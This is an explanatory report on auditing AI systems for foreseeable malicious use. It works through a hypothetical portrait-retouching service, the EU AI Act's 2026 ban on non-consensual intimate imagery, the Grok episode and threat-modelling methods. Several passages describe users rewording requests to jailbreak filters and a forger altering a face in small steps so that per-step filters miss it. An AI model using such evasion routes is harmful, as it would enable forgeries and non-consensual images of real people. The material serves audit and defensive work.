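# Security audits of AI systems that cover foreseeable malicious use

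## Security audits, intended function and foreseeable misuse

A security audit of an AI system systematically examines the system and the company that operates it against stated criteria, then reports a conclusion about security. Audits of ordinary software look chiefly for ways an intruder could break in, copy data or make the program act against its operator's instructions. But people can also do serious harm with an AI system that nobody has broken into and that works as its maker intended. For example, a program that can tidy a portrait for a job application can also doctor one for blackmail. Audits that cover foreseeable malicious use examine this kind of misuse as well as break-ins.

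The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how people already use AI to create material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate imagery of people without their consent. These cases are well documented, but it is much less clear how common they are and how badly they hurt people, because systematic data remain scarce.

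Definitions of AI security differ on whether it covers malicious use. Bengio and colleagues define it as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code, and put malicious misuse under "safety". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes judging whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, which depends on what users do with it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what an audit covers. A security audit in the narrow sense would not examine misuse such as blackmail.

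### A portrait-retouching service

Suppose a company runs a website for retouching portraits. Customers open an account, upload a photograph and type the changes they want, such as lightening the shadows under the eyes, replacing a kitchen background with a grey backdrop or turning a T-shirt into a jacket. Most customers are job seekers, wedding photographers and people who want a better profile picture. The company's advertising and instructions describe a flattering but truthful portrait, and that description defines the system's intended purpose.

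The service has four parts. An image model makes the edits. Filters check requests and finished pictures, and refuse some of them. An account system records who asked for what and takes payment. A photo store keeps originals and results for thirty days so that customers can download them again.

The obvious attack on this service is theft, in which someone exploits a fault in the download page to copy the photographs of several thousand customers. Malicious use can instead come from paying customers with their own accounts. One man uploads a picture of a colleague, taken from her social-media page, and obtains an image of her undressed. Another, a forger, uploads a portrait and edits the face step by step until it would pass for somebody else's on an identity card.

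### Function, attack and misuse

An auditor can put three separate questions to this service.

To check that a system for removing shadows from portraits works as intended, testers might submit a thousand portraits and see whether the shadows are gone and the sitter is still recognisable. Bengio and colleagues call a system reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which its developers designed it. They call a failure to operate as intended a malfunction.

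The auditor checks whether someone can attack the system. For theft of the photographs, this means finding out whether an outsider can get into the place where they are stored, or whether one customer can open another's pictures.

*Can someone use the system to harm others while it works as designed?* The forged identity photograph shows that they can. The model followed each instruction and no secrets leaked from the store, but the forger still got a usable forgery.

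Good results on tests of function and resistance to attack give no assurance about misuse, and better function may even make misuse worse. A model that retouches faces more convincingly also produces more convincing forgeries. The usual tests miss this harm. Functional tests measure whether users get what they requested, and the forger did. Tests of a site's defences check whether outsiders can get in without permission, but the forger logged in with a password. Satisfaction surveys often miss the victim as well, because someone whose colleague used the site to undress her picture may never have had an account.

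Attack and misuse overlap, which causes some confusion. If the filters refuse requests for nudity and the man rewords his request until one gets through, he has made the system disobey its operator. This is a kind of attack called jailbreaking, and he carries it out for a malicious use. Testing for misuse has to cover more than jailbreaks, though, because misuse can occur without an attack. The forger asks for a "plain grey background" and a "slightly narrower nose", which are requests the service exists to satisfy, and there may be no refusal for him to get around.

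Some misuse is not malicious. A customer who sends her dermatologist a retouched portrait with the mole removed is using the service outside its intended purpose and may come to harm, but she means none. Lawyers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for, roughly, any use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from predictable human behaviour, which includes malicious use but is not limited to it.

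*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also separates these matters. It calls for auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms arising from people's relationships with AI, such as addiction or emotional dependence. A customer who cannot stop altering her own face would fall under the last category, since her case involves neither an attack nor malicious use.

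### Audits and other kinds of test

ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, gives the most widely used definition of an audit. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements the auditor checks the evidence against, which can come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or the company's own policies.

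Under this definition, an audit covers misuse when its criteria include it, so a good deal depends on who chooses them. If the retouching company's criteria cover only its customers and their data, a competent auditor can report full conformity without mentioning the forger.

Several neighbouring activities supply evidence to audits, and people often confuse them with audits. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general word. Within it, an evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and a verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. For security testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of terms from federal publications. Under NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working within set constraints try to defeat a system's security features. NIST's *red team exercise*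 entry describes something broader, a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. At the retouching company the differences would look like this:

| Activity | What someone does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures how often the filters refuse requests for nude images | A refusal rate |
| Verification | Checks whether the company deletes photographs after thirty days, as it promises | A confirmed or refuted claim |
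| Penetration test | Tries to reach other customers' photographs through the website | Weaknesses that an intruder could exploit |
| Red-team exercise | Acts as the thief, by any agreed route, including deceiving the support staff | An account of how far the thief would get |
| Audit | Compares such evidence, with records and interviews, against the criteria | Findings and a conclusion |

In AI, the term "red teaming" has moved away from its older meaning. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. Bengio and colleagues include the potential for misuse among the things a red team looks for, so a tester could also act as a malicious user, such as a forger. Under either description, red teaming is one of several sources of evidence. *Red Teaming AI Red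 Teaming* (2025) follows CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in placing it within a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Definitions of "audit" vary. Some writers distinguish process audits, which look at how a company builds and governs its system, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the system itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technology-oriented kind and calls the combination "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests something punitive done after the event. ISO's definition allows both kinds and includes internal audits, customers' audits of their suppliers, and audits by independent bodies. Brundage and colleagues propose audits conducted only by third parties with access to non-public information, and they grade the results by level of assurance, meaning how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

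For misuse, the more important issue is probably what gets tested. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, use aerospace as their model of a mature practice. External auditors in aerospace follow a standard that leaves a traceable record, and they test the whole system for faults in the whole system. AI practice mostly tests only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

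Suppose the retouching service closes the account of the man who digitally undressed his colleague, and he returns the next day with a new email address. Testing the image model would not reveal that weakness, because it lies in how the service handles accounts. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat how an AI system's parts are joined as central to the audit. Nearly two-thirds of those propose or conceptualise a method rather than apply an existing one. The search ended in November 2024 and so misses recent work, but at that time whole-system audits of AI were mostly proposed rather than carried out.

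### Risk, controls and findings

Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes understanding these two quantities as the primary goal of risk assessment. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a given period and in a given setting, and severity is how bad it is for the people affected. One can be high while the other is low. For example, the retouching service may blur a customer's hair every day without much consequence, while a forged identity photograph may be rare but let somebody open a bank account in another person's name.

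A control is any technical or organisational measure that an auditor can check against a requirement, such as a rule that two employees must approve any access to the photograph store. Safeguards are the controls that make misuse harder or limit its harm, such as the filter that refuses nude images or a limit on how many faces a new account may upload.

A finding is a recorded gap between what the criteria require and what the evidence shows, or a demonstrated route to harm. (ISO uses the word more widely, to include evidence that the company meets a requirement.) For example, an auditor might record that "the filter refused 940 of 1,000 requests for nude images, but the policy requires it to refuse all of them." Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and NIST defines it similarly in its *residual risk* entry. It is rarely zero. For example, even a perfect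 nudity filter would not stop the forger.

### From first contact to follow-up

An audit follows a fairly standard sequence, which ISO sets out for management systems and which applies to AI with some additions. The auditor first contacts the company and establishes whether the audit is feasible. The auditor then prepares by reading the documents, setting the scope and criteria and, if misuse is in scope, deciding which malicious uses to consider and modelling who might attempt them and how. The main work is collecting and verifying evidence through interviews, records, checks of controls and red-team tests. ISO expects this evidence to come from samples because time and money are limited, so a clean result never means that the auditor looked everywhere. The auditor draws findings from the evidence, judges how serious they are, reaches a conclusion and reports it. The company then fixes what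 it can, and a follow-up checks whether the fixes worked.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates the middle of this sequence with the risk of leaking personal data, using published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The benchmark's testers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and then tried to get the model to reveal them. With no example of a leak to imitate, it revealed none. After one example it revealed 51%, and after three, 84%. On Eticas's scale from 0 to 5, these rates earn severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst of them sets the grade, an E. An average would have obscured how few examples it took to make the model leak most of the addresses. "Severity" here depends heavily on how often the test succeeds, whereas the word ordinarily refers to how much a victim suffers.

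### The lack of agreed procedures

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a set of priorities for AI security, drawn from more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society. After interviews, 14 participants refined and scored the candidate priorities in a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and the attention an area already receives.

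The case for such protocols is that written standards have multiplied without a matching increase in ways to check compliance. Regulators cannot readily tell whether a company complies, and a compliant company has no accepted way to show it. Companies that buy AI systems cannot readily judge their suppliers either. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them. There is also no agreement on what to test, and many attacks specific to AI have no reliable testing tool. Gekker and colleagues also warn that if an audit rewards paperwork, companies will improve their paperwork rather than their security.

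The ranking is limited evidence because it records the opinions of a small group whose main concern was the most capable systems, which are very different from a retouching website. The lead author works for Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming and audits, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this, and RAND, the research institute that employs several authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. The modest cost-effectiveness score for audit protocols does not look like an attempt to promote Irregular's services, although specifications for red teaming, which Irregular also sells, came second on that list.

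Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who also work for an audit firm, make the same complaint about missing procedures. They count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and find that almost all of them list risks without showing how to test for them. They publish their own method for leaked personal data, including the thresholds, but keep the thresholds for their other risks private. This is understandable for a business, but it makes it hard for the field to agree on procedures.

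Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether audit protocols work, specifically whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well later have fewer incidents. Those studies will need to examine misuse separately, because the two examples Gekker and colleagues give of risks that existing audit procedures don't fit are both attacks on the system. One is the poisoning of training data, and the other is distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another on its outputs. A protocol built around these attacks would not cover a paying customer who uses the system to forge identity photographs.

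## Deciding which malicious uses are foreseeable

An auditor cannot examine every way someone might do harm with a system, so they must choose which malicious uses to cover. The usual test in European law is whether a misuse is "reasonably foreseeable". The phrase comes from product safety, where it applied mostly to careless or mistaken users rather than criminals, so there is some doubt about how far it covers malicious use.

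### From product safety to the AI Act

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC Guide 51 for people who write safety standards. Its 2014 edition defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of users, including children and elderly people. For example, a chair manufacturer does not design its chairs as ladders but can expect people to stand on them to change light bulbs.

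ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses nearly the same definition, and its 2019 edition adds that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A related standard on the usability of medical devices, IEC 62366-1, sets an outer limit called "abnormal use". A use is abnormal if the user deliberately departs from normal use and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the device's user interface. Sabotage is one of the standard's examples, but intent alone does not make a use abnormal.

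Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The part about other systems goes beyond Guide 51. At the portrait-retouching service, it would cover a program that collects faces from social media and submits them by the thousand.

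The definition is somewhat circular, since it explains "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, helps a little by using the older phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" and tying it to the characteristics and use of the particular system.

### Whether predictable behaviour includes crime

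On a narrow reading, Article 3(13) covers mistakes and shortcuts but not deliberate crime. Guide 51's examples are people who might misunderstand a product, and we do not usually hold knife makers responsible for stabbings. The Act also deals with hostile outsiders separately, in its cybersecurity duties. The note in ISO 14971 does not refute this reading, because intentional misuse need not be malicious. For example, a nurse might silence an alarm so that a patient can sleep.

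On a broad reading of Article 3(13), a crime is foreseeable if people predictably commit it. The article contains no exception for bad motives, and a blackmailer's behaviour may well be easier to predict than a confused customer's.

A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act strongly favours the broad reading. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* added Article 5(1a), which covers systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The article makes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" part of the test for whether a provider's safeguards are good enough. Under recital 12, this misuse includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, and recital 15 notes that the same conduct may break criminal law. If the phrase excluded deliberate wrongdoing, the provision would achieve very little, because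 few people generate such images by accident.

The definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, so it would be odd for the same phrase to include criminals in Article 5 and exclude them elsewhere. This counts against the narrow reading even if its defenders reply that the amendment is a special rule for one kind of material. The broad reading is also less demanding than it may appear, because calling a crime foreseeable means that the provider should have thought about it but doesn't settle how much the provider must do to prevent it.

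### The Grok images

In late December 2025 the social media platform X added picture editing to its chatbot, Grok. Users soon generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users made and shared many of the pictures directly on X. Regulators opened investigations under EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

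Neither law fully addressed the problem. The Digital Services Act covers a tool built into a large platform, but it may not cover a separate app that digitally undresses people in photographs. By 20 January, the European Commission was considering a ban under the AI Act (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*). The European Parliament approved the amending regulation in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

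Seck and Maier, who work for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, argue that X had a duty to assess the risks of the editing feature before launching it. They infer from the flood of images that X very probably made no good-faith assessment. The evidence doesn't fully support that inference, because a company can assess a risk honestly and still underestimate it. It is much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, because apps for undressing photographs had existed since at least 2019 and Grok made a similar capability available to a very large number of people.

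### What Article 5(1a) prohibits

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of the amendment. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, so an app that advertises undressing is illegal without further inquiry. The retouching service has a different purpose. It breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

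1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
2. The outcome is reproducible.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

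The last condition most naturally means that a provider needs both prevention and correction. Under that reading, a service with an excellent filter would fail if nobody read the complaints.

The ban applies to people who use a system only if their purpose is to make the material. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who does so. That may be too broad, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people engaged in personal, non-professional activity. The man who undressed his colleague's picture at home may therefore fall outside the AI Act, though not necessarily outside criminal law. If so, the provider's safeguards matter more.

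Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If the retouching company has a turnover of €2 million, it could pay at most €140,000. Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, The Brussels Times reported.

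### Evidence for each condition

To judge whether the outcome is foreseeable, the auditor looks at what the system can do, regardless of how it is advertised. The retouching service can turn a T-shirt into a jacket by repainting the part of the picture where the T-shirt was. If the training pictures included nudes, the model can probably paint skin there instead. Useful evidence includes a description of the training data, a list of editing functions, complaints the company has received, and reports of the same misuse on similar services. Evidence that managers were surprised matters little, because the test is what a reasonable provider would have expected.

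Testing for reproducibility requires repeated trials because image models are partly random, and the same request can produce a harmless picture once and a nude the next time. Suppose a tester finds a wording that produces nudes from 27 of 30 portraits of adult volunteers who have agreed to the test. If the tester records the wording, settings and model version, and a colleague who follows the record gets a similar result, that is good evidence that the outcome is reproducible. A single picture that nobody can produce again is weak evidence, but still worth reporting. Article 5(1a) sets no minimum success rate, so the auditor should report the rate as well as a verdict.

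Auditors need legal advice before they gather evidence about child sexual abuse material in this way. Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation allows for red teaming to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law gives the testers a defence. Elsewhere, auditors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the contents of the training data and how the filters handle lawful material.

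To assess technical modification, the auditor needs a log of everything the testers changed. The retouching service is a simple case, because a customer who rewords a request in a browser has not modified the system. Models that anyone can download and alter are harder to judge. Retraining such a model on nudes would probably count as significant modification, but deleting the single line of code that runs a safety filter might not. While the ban was still a proposal, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, that liability should fall on whoever removes the safeguards and not on the original developer.

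To assess prevention, the auditor needs a list of the safeguards and measurements of how well each one works. Recital 12 lists possible measures, including removing unsuitable training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. The auditor can learn more by running the same requests with the filters on and off, since a model that never produces nudes either way is much safer than one that relies on a single filter.

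To check whether the company corrects reported misuse, the auditor samples abuse reports from its records, traces each one from its arrival to what the company did about it, and repeats the reported request to see whether it still works. Recital 12 also suggests that providers who keep control of a system through a website, as the retouching company does, could track how people misuse it, within the limits of privacy law.

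### How good the safeguards must be

Most of the argument about the ban concerns "reasonable and adequate". Parliament's earlier version would have exempted those who had implemented "effective" safety measures, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Seck and Maier objected in March 2026 that the proposals gave too little detail on which measures would be sufficient and that providers might interpret effectiveness differently. They wanted the law to require explanations, which independent technologists could check, of how the safeguards work and how effective they should be. Article 5(1a) does not require this.

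The final regulation partly answers the criticism. Article 5(1a) leaves "reasonable and adequate" undefined. Under recital 12, however, a measure must be reasonable for the specific system, and it is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. "Demonstrably" helps auditors because it implies that a written policy without test results is not enough, but "sufficiently" leaves room for two competent auditors to disagree about whether a filter that misses 6% of requests for nude images is adequate. A comparison with similar services would probably be the most useful evidence, but the state of the art changes quickly, so a filter that passes this year may fail next year.

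Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would use effort as the standard, and would not ban a system that people can bypass only with considerable difficulty. This seems sensible for a lone user experimenting with prompts. It works less well once somebody publishes a method, because a bypass that took one person a week to find might then take others a minute to copy. An auditor who adopts this standard should measure the effort of copying a known method as well as the effort of discovering it.

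Software also cannot determine from a picture whether the person in it agreed to the edit. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would require apps to obtain consent before editing images of real people, with exceptions for art and satire. Seck and Maier warn that checking consent could endanger people's privacy, especially that of sex workers. The retouching service can avoid most of this problem by refusing all nudity, which its intended purpose never requires, but a medical illustration service could not refuse all nudity.

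The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, press release, 2 December 2026). They will complement the existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibitions. The Commission describes those existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Until the court rules, an auditor who calls a safeguard adequate is giving an opinion and should give reasons for it.

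### Disclaimers

Many providers forbid misuse in their terms of service, and some may hope that this takes the misuse out of consideration. The Commission has addressed a similar hope in separate draft guidelines on which systems count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, released on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Its draft view is that a disclaimer alone does not exclude a high-risk use that remains feasible. Providers have some reason to describe a system's intended purpose narrowly, because classification depends heavily on it.

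High-risk classification and foreseeable misuse are separate legal questions, and the draft may change, but the reasoning also applies well to foreseeable misuse. If the retouching company adds the sentence "Do not use our pictures for identity documents", the forger can still use them, and the warning suggests that the company had thought of him. An auditor should treat a disclaimer as a weak safeguard and as fairly good evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse.

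### Drawing up the list

The ban covers only a small part of the ways people could misuse a retouching service. It does not apply to forged identity photographs, and it may not apply to pictures of women in bikinis, which Seck and Maier say made up many of the Grok images and can still cause great harm. An auditor who took the list of misuses from Article 5 could miss both, so auditors need a way to find candidate misuses that does not start from the law.

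An auditor can start by listing each of the system's capabilities in neutral words, leaving out the purpose. For example, "makes you look your best at interviews" becomes "changes clothing" and "changes the shape of a face". The neutral wording makes it easier to see that a forger could use the same function.

The auditor then collects past incidents, both at the company and at comparable services. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. The sites depicted 50 members in such material or associated them with it. Of these, 46 were women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Some of the other matches were search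 results whose content may have been removed or may never have existed.

The study is therefore better evidence of who is at risk than of how many images exist. It also found 22 members on pages that placed a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait. For the retouching service, this suggests that official portraits of women in public life are a likely target. A search for politicians' names cannot find someone whose picture a colleague altered and showed around the office, so the auditor needs other sources for private victims.

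Abuse reports can fill part of that gap. The company should have its own, and the supplier of its image model may publish or share others. The auditor should check who can file a report. If the form requires an account, it will miss reports from most people whose pictures somebody else uploaded.

Finally, the auditor considers the groups of people who use the service or could easily start to, and asks what each might want from every function on the list. Job seekers have little reason to undress anyone. A jealous former partner might, and needs only an account and a photograph. It helps to write each candidate as a full sentence that names the person, the function and the victim, which the auditor can later develop into a misuse case. For the retouching service, part of the result might look like this:

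| Possible misuse | Function | Grounds for expecting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man undresses a colleague's picture | Changing clothes | A complaint to the company; the Grok images | Examine |
| A former partner puts a woman in a bikini and posts the picture | Changing clothes | The Grok images | Examine, although the ban may not apply |
| A forger turns one face into another for an identity card | Reshaping faces | Accounts that edit one portrait in dozens of small steps | Examine |
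| A customer adds bruises to support a false accusation | Retouching skin | Capability only | Run a small test first |
| A couple removes the watermark from unpaid wedding pictures | Removing objects | Complaints from photographers | Leave to the copyright team |
| A gang hides coded messages in portraits | None in particular | None | Leave out |

The audit report should give the grounds for each decision as well as the decision itself. The auditor has to argue that a misuse is foreseeable if they inferred it from a capability, but not if it has already happened at the company, and readers should be able to tell which is which. The auditor should also record the reasons for leaving a misuse out. Seck and Maier criticise the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models because it lets providers decide for themselves whether to assess the risk of intimate images. Written reasons do not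 remove that kind of discretion, but they let others challenge how it is used.

The list of foreseeable malicious uses goes out of date when the system changes. Grok could not edit users' photographs at first, and a list made then might reasonably have given this misuse little attention. The auditor should start the list again whenever the system gains a function that accepts pictures of real people.

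### The objection that everything is foreseeable

A retouching service has few functions, but a general-purpose chatbot can write, translate, program and give advice on nearly any subject. Almost any crime that involves words could therefore involve the chatbot, and anyone can predict this without doing research. If every misuse is foreseeable, an audit has no natural limit. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann raise the legal side of this worry when they write that liability for "every conceivable use" of a product poses significant problems.

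Not every conceivable misuse is foreseeable. Guide 51 refers to behaviour that is *readily* predictable, and the evidence for a misuse can be strong or weak. Thousands of people used Grok to undress photographs, while the gang with its coded portraits is hypothetical. Auditors can therefore rule out many candidates as unlikely. But this works poorly for new capabilities, which have no history of misuse, so an auditor who waited for incidents would always be too late to prevent the first ones.

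A misuse with no track record may still deserve attention if it could ruin someone's life. Severity can't be the only criterion, though, because with enough imagination one can think of a catastrophic misuse of any system.

The most useful consideration is often how much the system adds to what people could already do. Suppose that 60 of 100 skilled forgers could make a passable identity photograph with ordinary editing software, and 65 could with the retouching service. The service adds little for them. If the figures for beginners are 2 and 50, it adds a great deal, and the auditor should concentrate on beginners. Providers sometimes reply that people could do the same harm with other tools, and this comparison tests that claim fairly. It has to include speed, cost and scale as well as success. For example, skilled people could fake nude photographs long before Grok, but they could not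 make thousands in a few days.

These replies only partly answer the objection. At the level of broad categories such as fraud or harassment, nearly every misuse of a general-purpose system probably is foreseeable. Foreseeability therefore helps an auditor choose which misuses to cover less than it would for a retouching website, and the auditor has to rely more on likelihood, severity and how much the system adds to what a misuser could already do. The legal worry is also smaller than it looks, because under Article 5(1a) a provider whose system has a lawful purpose does not break the ban merely because a misuse was foreseeable. The outcome must also be reproducible without significant modification, and the safeguards must fall short.

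## Modelling the threats to a system and the misuse of it

After choosing which malicious uses to examine, an auditor has to work out how each one could happen. The usual tool is a threat model, a structured account of who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and to whom. Security engineers have long built such models to protect systems from attackers, but their standard methods need some changes to cover customers who misuse a working system.

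*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard threat-modelling process in four steps. An analyst sets out the scope of the system, identifies the threats to it, looks for countermeasures, and checks that nothing important is missing. An auditor follows much the same steps but finishes with a list of things to test, and pays more attention to people outside the system.

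### Drawing the system

The analyst usually begins with a data flow diagram, which shows how data enters, moves through and leaves the system. Rectangles stand for outsiders such as customers, circles for processes, and arrows for the data passing between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data crosses between parts with different rights. For example, a customer of the portrait-retouching service may upload a photograph but not run programs on the company's servers, so a trust boundary lies between the customer's browser and the website.

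In a simple diagram of the service, a photograph and a typed request travel from the customer through the account system to a filter, then to the image model. A second filter checks the finished picture, which goes to the photo store and back to the customer. Support staff can open the store, so they need their own boundary. If the company rents its image model from a supplier, there is another boundary where the photographs leave the company.

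The diagram should show the system as it really runs, according to *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft's threat-modelling guide for developers. Microsoft warns that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. The retouching service has such a gap. One filter checks each request and the other checks each finished picture, but neither compares the tenth version of a portrait with the original, so a forger can get past both by changing a face a little at a time.

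Most diagrams stop where the data leaves the system, which is too early for modelling misuse because the harm happens after the download. The auditor should extend the diagram to the office that issues identity cards, the bank that accepts them, the chat group where someone posts a picture, and the people in the pictures.

### Assets, people and adversaries

Microsoft advises teams to decide what they want to protect before they think about attacks. Its list of common assets includes users' safety, their trust in the system, sensitive user and business data, and the integrity of the instructions the system receives. This is a good list for a company concerned about its customers, but victims of misuse may not be customers, so an auditor needs a separate list of people who could be harmed. For the retouching service, that list would include everyone who appears in an uploaded photograph and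 anyone whose name a forger might use.

Microsoft also suggests asking early what the system should never do. The retouching company can easily accept a rule that the system must never return a nude picture. A rule that it must never return a portrait of a different person is harder to accept, because customers pay the company to change how they look, and somebody has to decide when a slimmed face no longer looks like the same person.

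The auditor then describes the adversaries. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) proposes recording each one's resources, skills and objectives. In its model of an online laboratory for teaching computer security, one adversary, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on a target. Another, the "Nazgul", has superior technical skills and the backing of an organisation, and may spend up to 90 days. These time limits are assumptions, but the auditor can use them to decide how hard a tester should try. At the retouching service, the jealous colleague might have one evening and no technical skill, while a forgery ring might have several weeks and a hundred accounts.

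### What STRIDE covers

Many analysts list the threats using STRIDE, a set of six categories that originated at Microsoft. They consider whether each kind of threat could arise at each part of the diagram.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the retouching service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A thief logs in as a wedding photographer |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder replaces stored portraits |
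| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it happened | A customer denies ordering a picture, and the company has no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to see it | One customer opens another's photographs |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone floods the site with uploads |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer reaches the controls meant for staff |

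These categories work well for the theft of photographs but badly for the forger. He logs in under his own account, edits only the picture he uploaded, pays his bill, sees nobody else's data, leaves the site running and has the same rights as any other customer, so an analyst could check all six categories and correctly record no threat from him.

The man who undresses his colleague's picture fits STRIDE slightly better. If he rewords his request to get past a filter, an analyst could call that elevation of privilege, since he obtains something the company does not allow him. Work on repudiation would also help to trace him, because a reliable log ties the picture to his account. But if the filter misses his original request, there is no elevation of privilege, and his colleague is harmed just as much. STRIDE's categories concern properties of the system, such as confidentiality and availability,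 and she can be harmed even when none of these fails.

An analyst can extend STRIDE by redrawing the system to include the bank. The forged photograph then becomes a case of spoofing, with the bank as the target. Ditz and colleagues extend the method similarly, by treating the people who supervise an AI system as part of an IT application and widening "attack vector" to include anything that undermines the supervision. Widening the system this way works for forgery because the forger has to defeat the bank's identity check, but it does little for the undressed picture, where the man doesn't need to deceive any other system.

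### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Software designers often describe what a program should do through "use cases", accounts of complete interactions such as withdrawing cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox adapted the idea to security with the "abuse case", a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors, or a stakeholder. Because it includes harm to stakeholders, the definition covers people whom STRIDE leaves out.

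McDermott and Fox insist that an abuse case must include the harm itself. An intruder seeing a secret key is not yet an abuse case, but it becomes one if the intruder posts the key on a public website. Similarly, an altered face hurts no one until the forger uses it, so the auditor has to continue the case to that point, which means finding out how identity checks work outside the company.

They also ask for the smallest abuse of privilege that would be enough to do the harm. The forger needs only an ordinary customer account, so tighter limits on staff access, which security audits commonly recommend, would not affect him.

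Two years later, Sindre and Opdahl developed a closely related idea, the misuse case, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They define it as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a specific stakeholder. They draw misuse cases in the same diagram as ordinary use cases, with the colours inverted, and add arrows to show which functions prevent or detect the misuse. Other arrows run from a misuse case to the ordinary functions that the misuser needs. They consider these arrows quite important because people can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions.

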